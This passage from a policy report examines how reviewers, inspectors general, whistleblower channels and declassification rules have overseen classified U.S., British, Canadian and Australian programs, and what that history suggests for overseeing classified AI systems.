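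The board's technical staff still inspect plants. Before leaving, Summers gave senior staff some limited powers, including the power to require reports from the department, according to Exchange Monitor. But after a year without a quorum, the board can no longer make formal recommendations and can offer "only nonbinding advice," according to the GAO, quoted in The Spokesman-Review. The department could always reject a recommendation, but the secretary had to respond publicly, and the board can no longer require that.

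The board has had internal troubles as well as outside political ones. According to the GAO, earlier assessments blamed a decline in the board's effectiveness largely on dysfunctional relationships among its members. The GAO found that the agency had since fixed most of the problems.

### Lawyers before the surveillance court

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides whether the government may spy on suspected foreign agents inside the United States. The chief justice picks its eleven judges from the ordinary federal courts. For most of the court's history, its judges heard only the government's side. In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed that the court had allowed the agency to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Two years later Congress told the court to use cleared outside lawyers, known as amici curiae, or "friends of the court."

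The court must appoint one of these lawyers if a case involves a "novel or significant interpretation of the law," unless it finds that an appointment is "not appropriate." *Amici Curiae in the FISA Courts* (Patel and Koreh, 2022) describes a broad use of this exception about two weeks after the law passed, in a ruling on whether bulk collection could continue temporarily. Judge Dennis Saylor agreed that Congress wanted an outside lawyer for this kind of question, but he ruled without one because he thought the answer was obvious. Judges who have heard only one side can't easily tell whether an answer is obvious.

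The courts' administrators publish the number of appointments each year in the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities*:

| Year | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointments | 4 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 7 |

The figures up to 2020 come from Chin's *Introducing Independence to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court*. The 2021 figure is the total of 25 given in *Reforming 702*, by the privacy group EPIC, minus the earlier figures. The figures for 2022 to 2024 come from the official reports for those years. The figures count a person twice if both the court and its appeals court appoint that person in the same case, which inflates the total for 2018. Even so, they are very small compared with the number of applications,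 which ranged from 579 to 1,752 a year between 2015 and 2020.

The rise in 2024 followed a law Congress passed that April, which told the court to appoint an outside lawyer for its reviews of Section 702, a program that collects foreigners' messages from American companies and picks up many Americans' messages in the process. The court can still decline if an appointment would be inappropriate or cause undue delay, but it made no such finding in 2024, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts. In the March 2025 review, the court again appointed outside lawyers, to consider how the government's plans for collecting intelligence on drug trafficking would affect the program's rules, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) reports.

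Simon Chin interviewed six of the seven lawyers who had served on the panel by 2021, and two of them said that access to information was what most needed reform. In 2015, for example, Amy Jeffress reviewed the FBI's rules for handling Section 702 data. The court had approved an earlier set of rules in 2011, so she tried to show that the new ones were different, but she could not get the 2011 rules to check whether the wording had changed. The court approved the new rules. She had also been working in a conference room at the Justice Department, her opponent in the case, and the room closed at 5 p.m. and on weekends. The lawyers later got their own rooms in the courthouse, open at all hours, and several told Chin that the judges had come to value the lawyers more.

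Patel and Koreh found that the courts mostly rejected the outside lawyers' arguments and forced changes only where there was overwhelming evidence that agencies had broken the rules. Most of those changes were modest. The best-known success is the 2018 review of Section 702. The FBI had been searching the data for Americans in large batches, in one case using more than 70,000 identifiers linked to people with access to its own buildings and systems. Three outside lawyers took part in the review, and the court ruled that the FBI had to keep track of its searches for Americans. The appeals court agreed in 2019. FBI staff then had to record these searches and write down a reason before reading the results.

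The possibility of an appointment may also influence the government, which the table doesn't show. No outside lawyer was appointed in 2017, but according to emptywheel's *In 2017 the Government Withdrew Three FISA Collection Requests* (2018), the government dropped three requests that year rather than face one. This is a blogger's reading of a short official report, and the government may have had other reasons.

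The court also does a lot of checking without outside lawyers. The Department of Justice (2026) reports that in 2025 the court received 257 draft applications for searches or electronic surveillance, modified 82 of the proposed orders, denied 15 in part and rejected three drafts completely. The court's permanent legal advisers review drafts before a judge does. But much of this review happens by phone and email, so it may leave little record, and nobody involved has the job of opposing the government.

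### The privacy board

Congress made the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board an independent agency in 2007 to check that counterterrorism programs respect people's rights. Its members serve six-year terms and can stay for up to a year afterward, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). The Senate did not confirm a full-time chair until May 2013, a month before the first Snowden leaks.

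In January 2014 the board reported on the bulk collection of phone records. It explained that these records, taken together, can reveal as much about someone's life as the content of their calls. It concluded, by three votes to two, that the program had no sound legal basis and should end. It also recommended that the surveillance court hear from outside lawyers. In 2015 Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection and created the panel of amici, but gave the panel weaker powers than many reformers wanted.

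The board had less success with Section 702. In September 2023 a three-to-two majority recommended that the government get the court's approval before reading Americans' messages found in the data. In April 2024 the House of Representatives rejected a similar requirement in a tied vote. In both cases the board had access to secret files and published a long report. But newspapers had already exposed the program it reported on in 2014, and that program's legal authority was about to expire.

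On January 21, 2025, the day after President Trump returned to office, a White House official emailed two of the board's Democratic members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, and asked them to resign within two days. They refused, and the president dismissed them, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). He also dismissed the third Democrat, Sharon Bradford Franklin. That left one member, too few for a quorum, so the board could no longer issue reports in its own name.

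A judge ruled in May 2025 that LeBlanc and Felten had been dismissed illegally and ordered their reinstatement. In July the federal appeals court in Washington suspended the order while it considered the case (D.C. Circuit, 2025). The court then put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided whether the president could dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission (Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues, 2025, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*). The case was still on hold in January 2026.

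LeBlanc told Just Security that the loss of the quorum affected the debate over renewing Section 702 in 2026. He also mentioned an agreement on moving Europeans' personal data to the United States, because European officials had relied on the board's independent reports when they accepted it.

### Britain and Canada

The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, currently Sir Brian Leveson, leads a group of judges who authorize and inspect the use of surveillance powers by more than 600 public bodies, including the intelligence agencies, according to Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 16th December 2025* (2025). A minister's warrant to use the most intrusive powers takes effect only after one of the judges approves it. None of the American bodies described here can block a project in this way.

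That power depends on what the agencies disclose. In early 2019 MI5, the domestic security service, told the commissioner, then Sir Adrian Fulford, that it had been storing intercepted data without the safeguards the law required. Some of its staff had known about the problem for years, while the judges had been approving warrants on the understanding that the data was secure. Fulford concluded that MI5 had broken the law and put its warrant applications under closer scrutiny until it fixed the system, which forced a change within months of the disclosure.

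Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA), set up in July 2019, is an independent body that reports to Parliament on whether security work is lawful, reasonable and necessary. It can't order changes, but departments respond to its recommendations with plans for carrying them out, and NSIRA tracks whether they do.

Both countries' reviewers have begun to look at AI. In spring 2025 the British commissioner's office, IPCO, published two documents on public bodies' use of AI in connection with surveillance powers (IPCO 2025). Its six-person Technology Advisory Panel is led by the computer scientist Dame Muffy Calder, whose research includes AI. Computer Weekly describes the panel's members as academics, former spies and technical experts. They work part-time and could not examine many AI systems in detail across 600 organizations.

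Canada has gone further with a review of AI across all its national security and intelligence work, which NSIRA announced in October 2025 in a letter to the prime minister and twelve other ministers. According to NSIRA's *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the agency will examine how departments define, use and govern AI, may ask for access to their systems, and may inspect some of them independently. The tools are often mundane. The Canadian Security Intelligence Service, for instance, planned to test AI for transcribing audio and translating documents in early 2026, according to CFJC Today's *How Canadian agencies are embracing AI tools to defend national security* (2026). NSIRA calls the review a baseline to guide later ones, and its letter gives no date for the results. Inspecting the systems would reveal much more about safety than reviewing policies,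 but in the letter NSIRA only keeps that option open.

### Who controls the clearance

A program that can revoke its reviewers' clearances can remove its critics. J. Robert Oppenheimer led the Los Alamos laboratory during World War II and then chaired the main scientific advisory committee of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). In 1949 the committee advised against a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. The AEC revoked his clearance in 1954, after a hearing in which Edward Teller testified against him. The stated reasons included his past associations with communists, but his advice on the bomb was also part of the case. The energy secretary voided the decision in 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death.

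Such cases seem to be rare, perhaps because the government can get the same result more quietly. In 2018, the Energy Department redefined what the safety board was entitled to see, without revoking anyone's clearance. Jeffress had a clearance and still couldn't get the 2011 rules. The law on outside lawyers leaves the government in control of classified information and does not require it to give them anything legally privileged. At least once, the court itself refused to let one of these lawyers consult another member of the panel, although both had clearances.

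Having another branch of government appoint the reviewers helps with part of this. Congress chose the Drell panel, so the Pentagon had no say in who sat on it. Federal judges can see secret files without a clearance because of their office, so an agency can't shut out a judge it dislikes. But the outside lawyers the judges appoint need clearances from the executive branch. Cleared staff at AI companies are in the same position, since the customer decides whether they keep their access.

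Fixed terms have given reviewers limited protection. LeBlanc and Felten had them, but the law creating their board does not explicitly require the president to have a reason for dismissing a member, and courts disagreed about whether it does so implicitly. In Britain, the government generally can't remove the commissioner without a vote of both houses of Parliament. Fixed terms also don't ensure that empty seats are filled. The nuclear safety board shrank to one member without a president firing anyone.

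### A small pool of experts

Few people understand a secret field without having worked in it. Foster had directed the Livermore weapons laboratory before he joined the Drell panel. Three of the surveillance court's first five outside lawyers had worked at the Justice Department, and by 2021 four of the five on the court's panel had. One of these lawyers told Chin that few lawyers outside the government had both a high clearance and experience with this kind of surveillance. John Cline, the only early member with much experience defending people in such cases, resigned in December 2017 after two years without being assigned a case by the court.

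Reviewers who have worked in a field can still be critical of it, though. Foster signed a report that criticized the Navy's newest warhead. In another case, the Justice Department's inspector general found serious errors in the FBI's applications to monitor Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order Appointing An Amicus Curiae* (2020) then appointed David Kris, who had once run the department's national security division, to assist the court. Kris told the court that the FBI's proposed fixes were not enough, and the court ordered more.

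How a reviewer's job is defined may matter more than where the reviewer used to work. Some of the outside lawyers thought they should argue for privacy, while others thought they should give the court their own view. Chin proposes replacing them with a permanent office whose duty is to oppose the government, with its own staff and the power to audit approved applications. This would not enlarge the pool of reviewers, but whether anyone argued against the government would no longer depend on a reviewer's temperament.

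Governments can also clear more reviewers before they need them. By 2023 the surveillance court had designated twelve people, according to EPIC's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC)*, and at least three were technical experts rather than lawyers. A similar panel for AI would have to recruit from a field where many of the best researchers work for companies that sell to the government.

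### Warning the public

A cleared reviewer who finds something alarming usually can't talk about it. The surveillance court's outside lawyers aren't allowed to discuss their cases. Of the 13 cases in which these lawyers were known to have filed briefs, Patel and Koreh counted only six with published briefs.

Most of the other bodies have some duty or power to publish. The Drell panel studied secret data, but Congress released an unclassified report, the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990). The British commissioner reports every year, and IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2024* (2025) has a chapter on errors and breaches. NSIRA can issue a special report when it thinks the public interest requires one. Its first, in 2024, covered how agencies had passed on intelligence about Chinese interference in Canadian politics.

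These reports are less useful for warning about something still secret. Governments usually check them for classified material before publication, and a yearly report can arrive long after the event. The public learned the details of MI5's data problem in June 2019 because the campaign group Liberty was already suing the government. A duty to publish a summary is still worth having because it at least prevents an agency from hiding that an objection was made, which the AEC did in 1956.

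### Which features went with influence

The objections that succeeded were mostly early or easy to satisfy. The AEC could move the Argonne reactor because nobody had built it yet, and the FBI could record its searches without giving them up. Redesigning the W88 would have cost the Navy far more, and a requirement for court approval might have slowed the FBI's investigations. If this pattern holds elsewhere, a reviewer who first sees an AI system when it is ready for deployment will mostly win small changes.

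Reviewers also did better when someone with power over the program acted on their findings. A judge acted in the FBI case, and Congress acted on phone records and the nuclear safety board's access. Of the reviewers, only the British judges could stop something themselves.

Seven bodies in three countries are too few to separate the effects of these features from one another or from luck. The sample also leans toward bodies that publish, so it would miss a highly influential secret panel. Changes within a single body are better evidence than comparisons between countries, because more stays the same. Appointments of outside lawyers rose from none in 2023 to seven in 2024, when Congress made them the default for Section 702 reviews. This suggests that the wording of a mandate matters, but it is only one year's change, and it measures how often the lawyers took part rather than whether they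 changed the outcome.

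## Inspectors general: access and findings

An inspector general works inside the department, with cleared staff and a legal right to its records. In principle, this official could examine a classified AI program without an invitation, while outside reviewers depend on someone to let them in.

### The MKULTRA inspection

In April 1953 Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, approved MKULTRA, a secret program to find drugs and other means of controlling human behavior. He exempted it from the agency's normal contracts and audits, although the CIA began limited audits within a year. The Technical Services Division, which supplied the agency's spies with equipment, ran the program and kept its records.

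The inspector general's office knew of the drug work by 1957, when it mentioned the work several times in a survey of the division, according to a later memo, CIA's *Kennedy Committee Interest in IG Surveys of OTS*. It did not inspect the work in detail until 1963, during another survey of the division. The inspector general, John Earman, made only one copy of the resulting report, CIA's *Report of Inspection of MKULTRA* (1963), because the subject was so sensitive.

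The inspectors described drug tests on people who did not know they were taking part. From 1955, agents of the federal Bureau of Narcotics gave them the drugs, and the CIA paid for safehouses for watching the effects. Some subjects were informers or suspected criminals, but the agents chose people "at all social levels". The agents had no scientific training and could seldom follow anyone beyond the first few hours. Some subjects were ill for hours or days, and at least one went to the hospital. Before each test, the program's managers considered whether an outside doctor might diagnose the illness correctly and so expose the program. Secrecy therefore gave them a reason to prefer drugs that doctors would not recognize.

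Earman's staff could ask for any file but often found little in it. Only two officials fully understood the program, and most of what they knew was not on paper. Nobody kept records of how the tests on unwitting people were planned or approved. To judge what the drugs could do, the inspectors used a 1960 study by Sidney Gottlieb, the chemist who had guided MKULTRA from the start. Gottlieb candidly reported that in eight years the CIA had used disabling drugs in only nine operations and that it had no effective truth serum or knockout pill, but the inspectors were still relying on the program's own head for evidence of how well it worked.

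The inspectors recommended ending the tests on unwitting people in the United States and limiting other tests to accredited research institutions. They also wanted a written annual review of each project, and auditors with access to the scientific records as well as the accounts. They acknowledged that the tests put citizens' rights at risk, but they argued for stopping them because exposure would damage the CIA. An ethics reviewer would also have objected to testing on foreigners, but the inspectors cited it as a reason the program could continue without the domestic tests. Some of this testing was already under way, and undercover agents overseas seemed better placed to do it.

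An internal reviewer got the CIA to suspend its tests on unwitting Americans, the program's worst practice, about eight years after they began. Richard Helms, who ran the agency's clandestine service, argued for resuming them but did not get permission. The safehouses stayed open until the mid-1960s, and some of the other research continued under a new name into the early 1970s. Nobody told the subjects what had happened to them, and the public learned of the drug tests only in 1975, when a presidential commission and a Senate committee investigated the CIA.

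By then most of the evidence was gone, because Helms and Gottlieb had the MKULTRA files destroyed in January 1973, shortly before Helms stepped down as director. In 1977 CIA staff answering a public records request found boxes of the program's surviving financial papers, and the Senate Intelligence Committee questioned the new director, Stansfield Turner, about them that August. Earman's report also survived, but the version the CIA approved for release in April 2019 still has passages blacked out.

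### The Army's inquiry after exposure

The Army ran its own classified studies on volunteers at Edgewood Arsenal from 1955 to 1975, using nerve agents, hallucinogens and blister agents, according to the Military Health System's *Edgewood Arsenal Chemical Agent Exposure Studies* (2015). The Army's inspector general investigated the studies only after a public scandal. In June 1975 the presidential commission revealed that an Army civilian employee had died in 1953, days after receiving LSD. The employee was Frank Olson, a scientist, whose drink CIA officers had drugged. The Army told Congress that its inspector general's inquiry was ordered on July 21, 1975.

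Taylor and Johnson's resulting report described how officials got around the Army's approval rules. The two men had much more to read than Earman's inspectors, because the approvals had left records going back to a request for volunteers in June 1942. But the Institute of Medicine notes that they found no document showing whether the Nuremberg Code had explicitly bound the Army in the years before it wrote its own rules. Their inquiry came too late to protect any of the volunteers.

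Earman got a dangerous practice stopped without informing the public, while the Army's investigators informed Congress about tests that had already ended. Neither office had authority over the other's agency, which mattered because the danger affected both agencies. An appendix to the 1977 Senate hearing, reproduced by the Schaffer Online Library of Drug Policy, faults the CIA for not informing the Army of Olson's LSD death, even though he was on the Army's payroll. The Army approved one of its LSD field projects partly because of a finding that the drug had no lasting effects.

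### What the law guarantees

Congress created inspectors general in many departments in 1978 and gave the CIA one with a basis in law in 1989. They have a right to their agency's records, can subpoena documents from contractors and report to Congress twice a year. In security matters, however, the head of the agency can overrule them. The relevant provisions appear in LegalFix's *Additional provisions with respect to the Inspector General*, OpenJurist's *50 USC 403q* and PolicyRisk's *Additional Provisions with Respect to the Department of Energy*, and work like this:

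| Agency | What its head can do | When | Notice to Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Department | Stop an audit or investigation, or deny access to information | The work needs information on operational plans, intelligence or other matters whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security | The inspector general reports the decision within 30 days, and the secretary then has 30 days to explain it |
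| CIA | Stop an audit, inspection, investigation or subpoena | The director finds this necessary to protect "vital national security interests" | The director sends the reasons to the intelligence committees within seven days |
| Energy Department | Deny access to Restricted Data and intelligence | The secretary finds this necessary to protect national security | The secretary tells the inspector general within seven days, who then informs Congress |

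A classified AI program at any of these agencies could easily meet the test. The main safeguard is the notice to Congress, since a secretary who blocks an inquiry must expect questions from the committees that approve the budget. There is little public evidence that anyone has used these powers, possibly because agencies can restrict access without invoking them. Officials kept the NSA's inspector general out of the 2001 surveillance program for months and, as far as is known, did not invoke any such power, so Congress received no notice.

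An agency can also dispute what the right to records covers. From 2010 the FBI withheld some material from the Justice Department's inspector general, arguing that other laws protected it. In July 2015 the department's Office of Legal Counsel largely agreed, concluding that the right to "all" records did not override the laws protecting wiretaps, grand jury evidence and consumer credit files. The department could therefore withhold such material from some of the inspector general's reviews. Congress responded with the Inspector General Empowerment Act of December 2016, under which only a law that expressly mentions inspectors general can limit their access. The act settled the dispute with the FBI but left the powers in the table intact, because the laws granting those powers do mention inspectors general.

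The Pentagon reports special access programs to Congress separately. Each year the defense secretary must send the four committees that oversee military policy and spending a report with a short description and cost estimate for each program. The Pentagon can't start a new program until it has notified the committees and waited 30 days. But if a program's details are too sensitive, the secretary can waive the normal report and inform only the chair and the senior minority-party member of each committee. Those eight people have little technical help and can't discuss the program with most of their colleagues, so Congress would know that such an AI program existed but would be poorly placed to judge whether the system was safe.

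Australia gives its inspector a stronger position. The Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, an office created by a 1986 law, stands outside the intelligence agencies it oversees, while the CIA's inspector general works under the director's "general supervision." The CIA director can also stop an inquiry, a power Australian agency heads lack. The Australian office can enter an agency's premises, demand documents and require witnesses to answer under oath, even if the answer would incriminate them. Its staff also inspect files regularly without waiting for a complaint. They check whether agencies act lawfully and properly and respect human rights, which is closer to ethics review than most American audits are. But the inspector-general can only recommend changes, and access to every file would not by itself enable the staff to find a fault in an AI model.

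### The review of CIA interrogations

The CIA's inspector general, John Helgerson, learned of the agency's secret detention program in November 2002, when the head of its clandestine service told his office about it. CIA interrogators had been using waterboarding since August. In January 2003 the same official reported that staff had used unauthorized methods on a prisoner, and Helgerson began a full review. Some employees had also told his office that they feared the program was violating human rights.

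Helgerson's team got much better access than Earman's had. They interviewed more than 100 people, collected over 38,000 pages of documents and visited an interrogation site. They also watched 92 videotapes of interrogations and compared them with the written logs. Eleven of the tapes were blank, and the team found a 21-hour gap in the recordings that included two waterboarding sessions.

Helgerson found that the Justice Department had approved a milder form of waterboarding than the one interrogators used. Its lawyers had relied on a written description, but on the tapes the interrogators poured far more water, and for longer, than the description implied. Helgerson also found that staff had threatened a prisoner with a handgun and a power drill, and that the CIA had sent poorly trained people to run one of its prisons. He concluded that the program had produced useful intelligence, but that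 it was hard to tell how much of it was due to the harsh methods.

The CIA's inspector general finished his report on the agency's interrogations in May 2004. In June the director, George Tenet, suspended the interrogation methods while lawyers and officials reviewed them, but the CIA was using some of them again within months. In 2005 the Justice Department approved the methods in new opinions that drew on the CIA's experience, including the medical monitoring that critics called research. The inspector general's review led to more supervision and documentation of the interrogations but did not end them. A reviewer who finds that a practice lacks proper legal approval can prompt the agency to obtain that approval.

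The public saw almost nothing of the report until May 2008, when the CIA released a heavily censored copy in a lawsuit brought by the American Civil Liberties Union. A much fuller version followed in August 2009, more than five years after Helgerson finished the report. The CIA had destroyed the tapes in November 2005, so his team's account became an important record of their contents.

The review also led the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, to order an internal inquiry in 2007 into how Helgerson's office conducted investigations. Helgerson kept his post, but in 2008 he agreed to changes that included an ombudsman to hear complaints about his staff.

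### Dismissals and empty posts

On January 24, 2025, the White House sent inspectors general across the government a two-sentence email saying that President Trump was removing them, citing "changing priorities." He dismissed 17 that month, according to the Washington Examiner's *Federal judge declines to reinstate eight inspectors general fired by Trump*. The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and specific reasons for each removal, but Trump gave neither.

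Eight of the dismissed inspectors general sued, including Robert Storch of the Defense Department. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found that the president had almost certainly broken the law but refused to reinstate them, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. She reasoned that the president could give proper notice and remove them again 30 days later. She paused the rest of the case, including a claim for back pay, until the Supreme Court decided a dispute over the Federal Trade Commission. The suit over the privacy board was waiting for the same decision.

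The court ruled on June 29, 2026, that Congress can't require the president to have a reason for removing members of that commission. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the majority based this on the president's control of executive power, and that the decision leaves many other officials' positions unclear. Inspectors general have only a right to notice and reasons, which may survive because it is weaker than the protection the court struck down. But the ruling makes it harder for Congress to give them, or a new AI safety body inside the executive branch, strong protection from removal. In July 2026 Judge Reyes reopened the inspectors' case and told both sides to prepare arguments on the remaining claims.

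Newhouse (2026) reported in *Who watches the watchdogs?* that the president had dismissed nearly 20 inspectors general by June 2026. By the advocacy group Public Citizen's count, he has removed more than all other presidents combined. The group links several of the removals to critical reports or to inspectors who passed on whistleblowers' disclosures. In *By leaving over 55% of presidentially appointed IG posts vacant*, the watchdog group CREW reports that the White House budget office withheld fiscal 2026 money from the inspectors' joint council, which trains their staff and hosts dozens of their websites and complaint hotlines.

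The offices that remain are doing less. The Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* (2026) found that inspectors general in Cabinet departments issued 15 percent fewer audit reports and 25 percent fewer investigative reports in the first half of fiscal 2026 than the average for 2020 to 2024. By the end of May, their offices had on average 19 percent fewer staff than in December 2024. These figures exclude the CIA and don't measure the quality of the reports. *From Watchdogs to 'Lapdogs'* (Katz and Alms, 2026) also describes canceled reports and deleted web pages.

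Some offices have still criticized powerful people. In December 2025, after Storch's dismissal, the Pentagon inspector general's office reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had put troops at risk by sharing plans for air strikes on Signal, a commercial messaging app. Hegseth had declined an interview, and the investigators had to take many of the messages from a magazine article. But that case was already public, and an inspector general who found a comparable problem in a secret AI program would have no press coverage to draw on.

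### How a worker can raise a concern

Inspectors general often hear about a secret program because someone inside it complains. In the intelligence agencies, a 1998 law sets out how an employee or contractor can take an "urgent concern" to Congress without breaking secrecy rules. Justia publishes a 2013 text of the law, which works in outline like this:

1. The worker reports the concern to the inspector general. Some agencies, including the NSA, have their own inspectors, who must pass it to the Pentagon's inspector general within seven days.
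2. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible, and sends a credible complaint to the head of the agency.
3. The head has seven days to forward it to the congressional intelligence committees.
4. If the inspector general does not find the complaint credible or does not pass it on accurately, the worker can contact the committees directly, but must first tell the head of the agency and follow instructions on how to do so securely.

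According to the U.S. Code, the law now also covers former employees and contractors for matters from their time in the job. An engineer who leaves an AI company after working on a classified contract could therefore still use this route.

The urgent concern procedure suits some safety concerns better than others. An urgent concern can be a serious or flagrant problem, a violation of law or a false statement to Congress, but not a difference of opinion about public policy. A worker who knows that someone falsified a model's test results has a clear case, but one who thinks the model fails too often to be used near civilians might be told that this is a policy judgment. The problem must also involve an intelligence activity, so someone on a classified weapons program may have to use the Pentagon's ordinary complaint system. A worker in a special access program can discuss the details only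 with an investigator who has been admitted to that program.

Agency heads have also held complaints back. In August 2019 the intelligence agencies' inspector general, Michael Atkinson, judged a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine to be urgent and credible. The acting Director of National Intelligence did not forward it to Congress within seven days, because the Justice Department had advised that it did not meet the legal definition of an "urgent concern". Congress received it in late September, after the dispute had become public. Trump dismissed Atkinson the following April.

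Workers who report problems risk their careers even when they follow the rules. Thomas Drake, a senior NSA official, helped the Pentagon's inspector general investigate waste in a surveillance project. He thought this official route had failed, and he later gave information to a newspaper reporter. In 2010 prosecutors charged him with crimes that could have brought decades in prison, but the case collapsed in 2011 and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor. His contact with the reporter makes the case an imperfect test of the official route. The law protects workers from reprisals, including the loss of a clearance, but they mostly depend on the government to enforce it.

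Recent changes may discourage complaints further. In September 2025 Hegseth told senior officers there would be "no more anonymous complaints" to the Pentagon's inspectors general. Lawmakers from both parties warned that the administration's moves would deter whistleblowers (Newhouse, 2025, *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about inspector-general independence*). A secret AI team may have only a few dozen members, so its managers could often guess who had complained even without a name.

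### Auditing an AI system

Inspectors general have begun to examine military AI, but their published work mostly covers standard audit subjects such as data security and contract management. In June 2020 the Pentagon's inspector general reported on how the department protected its AI data and technology, and found that some military offices and contractors had not enforced strong passwords or locked idle systems. In January 2022 the same office published an evaluation of Project Maven, which uses AI to find objects in images from drones and other sources. The evaluation covered how officials managed the contracts but not how often the software misidentified objects. The Pentagon's and the NSA's inspectors general also completed a joint evaluation of the NSA's use of AI in 2022, but they did not publish it at the time. No inspector general is publicly known to have tested whether a classified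 AI model behaves safely.

Even without such tests, an inspector general could do useful safety work by checking whether a program's officials have described it truthfully. Helgerson's staff could see, without medical expertise, that the waterboarding on the tapes differed from the description the lawyers had approved. An auditor could similarly compare an AI model's test logs with the summary a commander read before approving it, or check whether the version in use is the one engineers tested. Inspectors general handle such questions about records and authority well.

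Finding a danger that the developers have missed is much harder. The law on the intelligence agencies' inspector general, published by govinfo, calls for ability in accounting, financial analysis, law, management analysis, public administration or investigations, and the CIA's list is nearly the same. Neither list includes a technical field. These rules apply to the inspectors general themselves, who can hire specialists, and the Pentagon's office has used engineers to evaluate weapons programs. But the team listed in Helgerson's 2004 report consisted of investigators, inspectors, an auditor, a lawyer and support staff, with no doctor, although much of the review concerned medical risk. The offices don't publish how many machine learning specialists they employ, so a shortage is likely but unproven. To recruit them, the offices would have to compete with AI companies that pay far more, while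 shrinking themselves.

Reviews can also come too late. The CIA had been testing drugs on unwitting people for about eight years when Earman's office recommended stopping. Helgerson heard about the interrogations within months, because an official chose to tell him, and his review then took 16 months. An agency would probably replace a classified AI model before a similar review of it was finished.

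## Declassification after a fixed time

An inspector general's findings about a secret program can stay secret too, as those on the CIA's interrogations mostly did for five years. A time limit on secrecy is meant to ensure that outsiders can eventually read such findings, even if the agency objects. In theory, the limit also improves decisions long before the release date. If reviewers expect historians to read the file, they have a reason to write down their objections and evidence, and officials who overrule them have a reason to record a good argument.

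### Whether people decide better when they expect readers

No public study seems to have measured how the prospect of declassification affects what reviewers say inside classified programs. The nearest evidence comes from the US central bank, the Federal Reserve. In 1993, its interest rate committee agreed to publish full transcripts of its meetings after five years. The economists Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat compared what members said before and after the change. Newer members, who were still building their reputations, covered more topics and cited more data, but they also became more likely to conform. The economists concluded that the better preparation outweighed the conformity. Conformity would do more damage on a safety board, because its members' job includes disagreeing.

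Many members of that committee could expect to still be working when the transcripts appeared. After 25 years, most senior officials have retired and some have died, so the prospect of being read is probably a weaker incentive.

Officials can also keep records from later readers by destroying them, as the CIA did with MKULTRA files and interrogation tapes. As far as is known, neither decision was prompted by a declassification date, but a release rule does little unless someone outside the program holds a copy of the records.

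### The American rules

The 2009 executive order on classified information still applied in late 2026. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) issued binding notices under it in August, and in early December ISOO still listed them as current. Under the order, secrecy is supposed to run out in stages:

1. The official who first classifies a piece of information sets a date for its release, up to 25 years ahead, as the Congressional Research Service (2025) explains.
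2. Records more than 25 years old that have permanent historical value lose their classification automatically, even if nobody has reviewed them, unless the agency already has an approved exemption.
3. An agency that wants an exemption must apply at least a year before the deadline and describe the damage that release would do. The information must fall into one of nine categories.
4. Agencies can apply for further exemptions at 50 and 75 years, on stricter criteria.

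In one of the August notices, ISOO (2026) names 32 agencies and parts of agencies with approved exemptions. The CIA can exempt information in seven of the nine categories at 25 years and in three at 75. The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs spy satellites, can use all nine at both 25 and 50 years. These are permissions, so they don't show how many documents agencies withhold.

Two of the categories, state-of-the-art technology in a weapon system and current vulnerabilities of systems that bear on national security, fit AI safety findings especially well. In 2051, an agency should have trouble using the vulnerabilities category to keep secret a flaw in a model it stopped using in 2028, unless newer models share the flaw.

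Automatic release has gaps. Agencies routinely destroy records that lack permanent value, so if officials treated AI test logs as temporary, there would be none left to release. Restricted Data, which the order doesn't govern, has no 25-year limit. An AI model trained on secret warhead designs, and many of the tests on it, might therefore never have a release date. Since 1998 a law has also required agencies to check old files for nuclear information, so the process is not fully automatic.

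### The appeals panel

An outsider who doesn't want to wait can ask an agency to review a particular document. The agency has a year to answer and 180 days to decide an internal appeal. If it refuses or misses a deadline, the requester can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, which also approves the exemptions. The panel's members represent the State, Defense and Justice departments, the National Archives, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Advisor. Only the president can overturn its decisions. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the 2009 order ended a veto that the intelligence agencies had held over the panel's decisions since 2003.

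The panel often rules against secrecy. In fiscal 2024 it decided appeals over 33 documents and released 20 in full and six in part, according to ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). One set, about American involvement in Laos in 1961, had been wholly secret until then. Requesters choose which documents to appeal, so these results don't show what share of all secrets the panel would release, but they suggest that agencies keep some records secret for no good reason.

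The panel is also slow. Those 33 documents came from 14 appeals, and about 1,200 more appeals were waiting. Deciding them all at that pace would take more than 80 years, although the panel closed another 44 appeals that year without a decision. The oldest appeal pending in 2024 dated from 2008, according to LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024).

More than half of the waiting cases are there because an agency missed a deadline, according to ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). Under new procedures that ISOO (2026) issued in August, the panel can send such a case back, which gives an agency that never answered a request another year to respond. Agencies must also update their classification guides to follow the panel's rulings. This change looks more promising because one ruling on a type of information could settle many appeals.

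### How much comes out, and when

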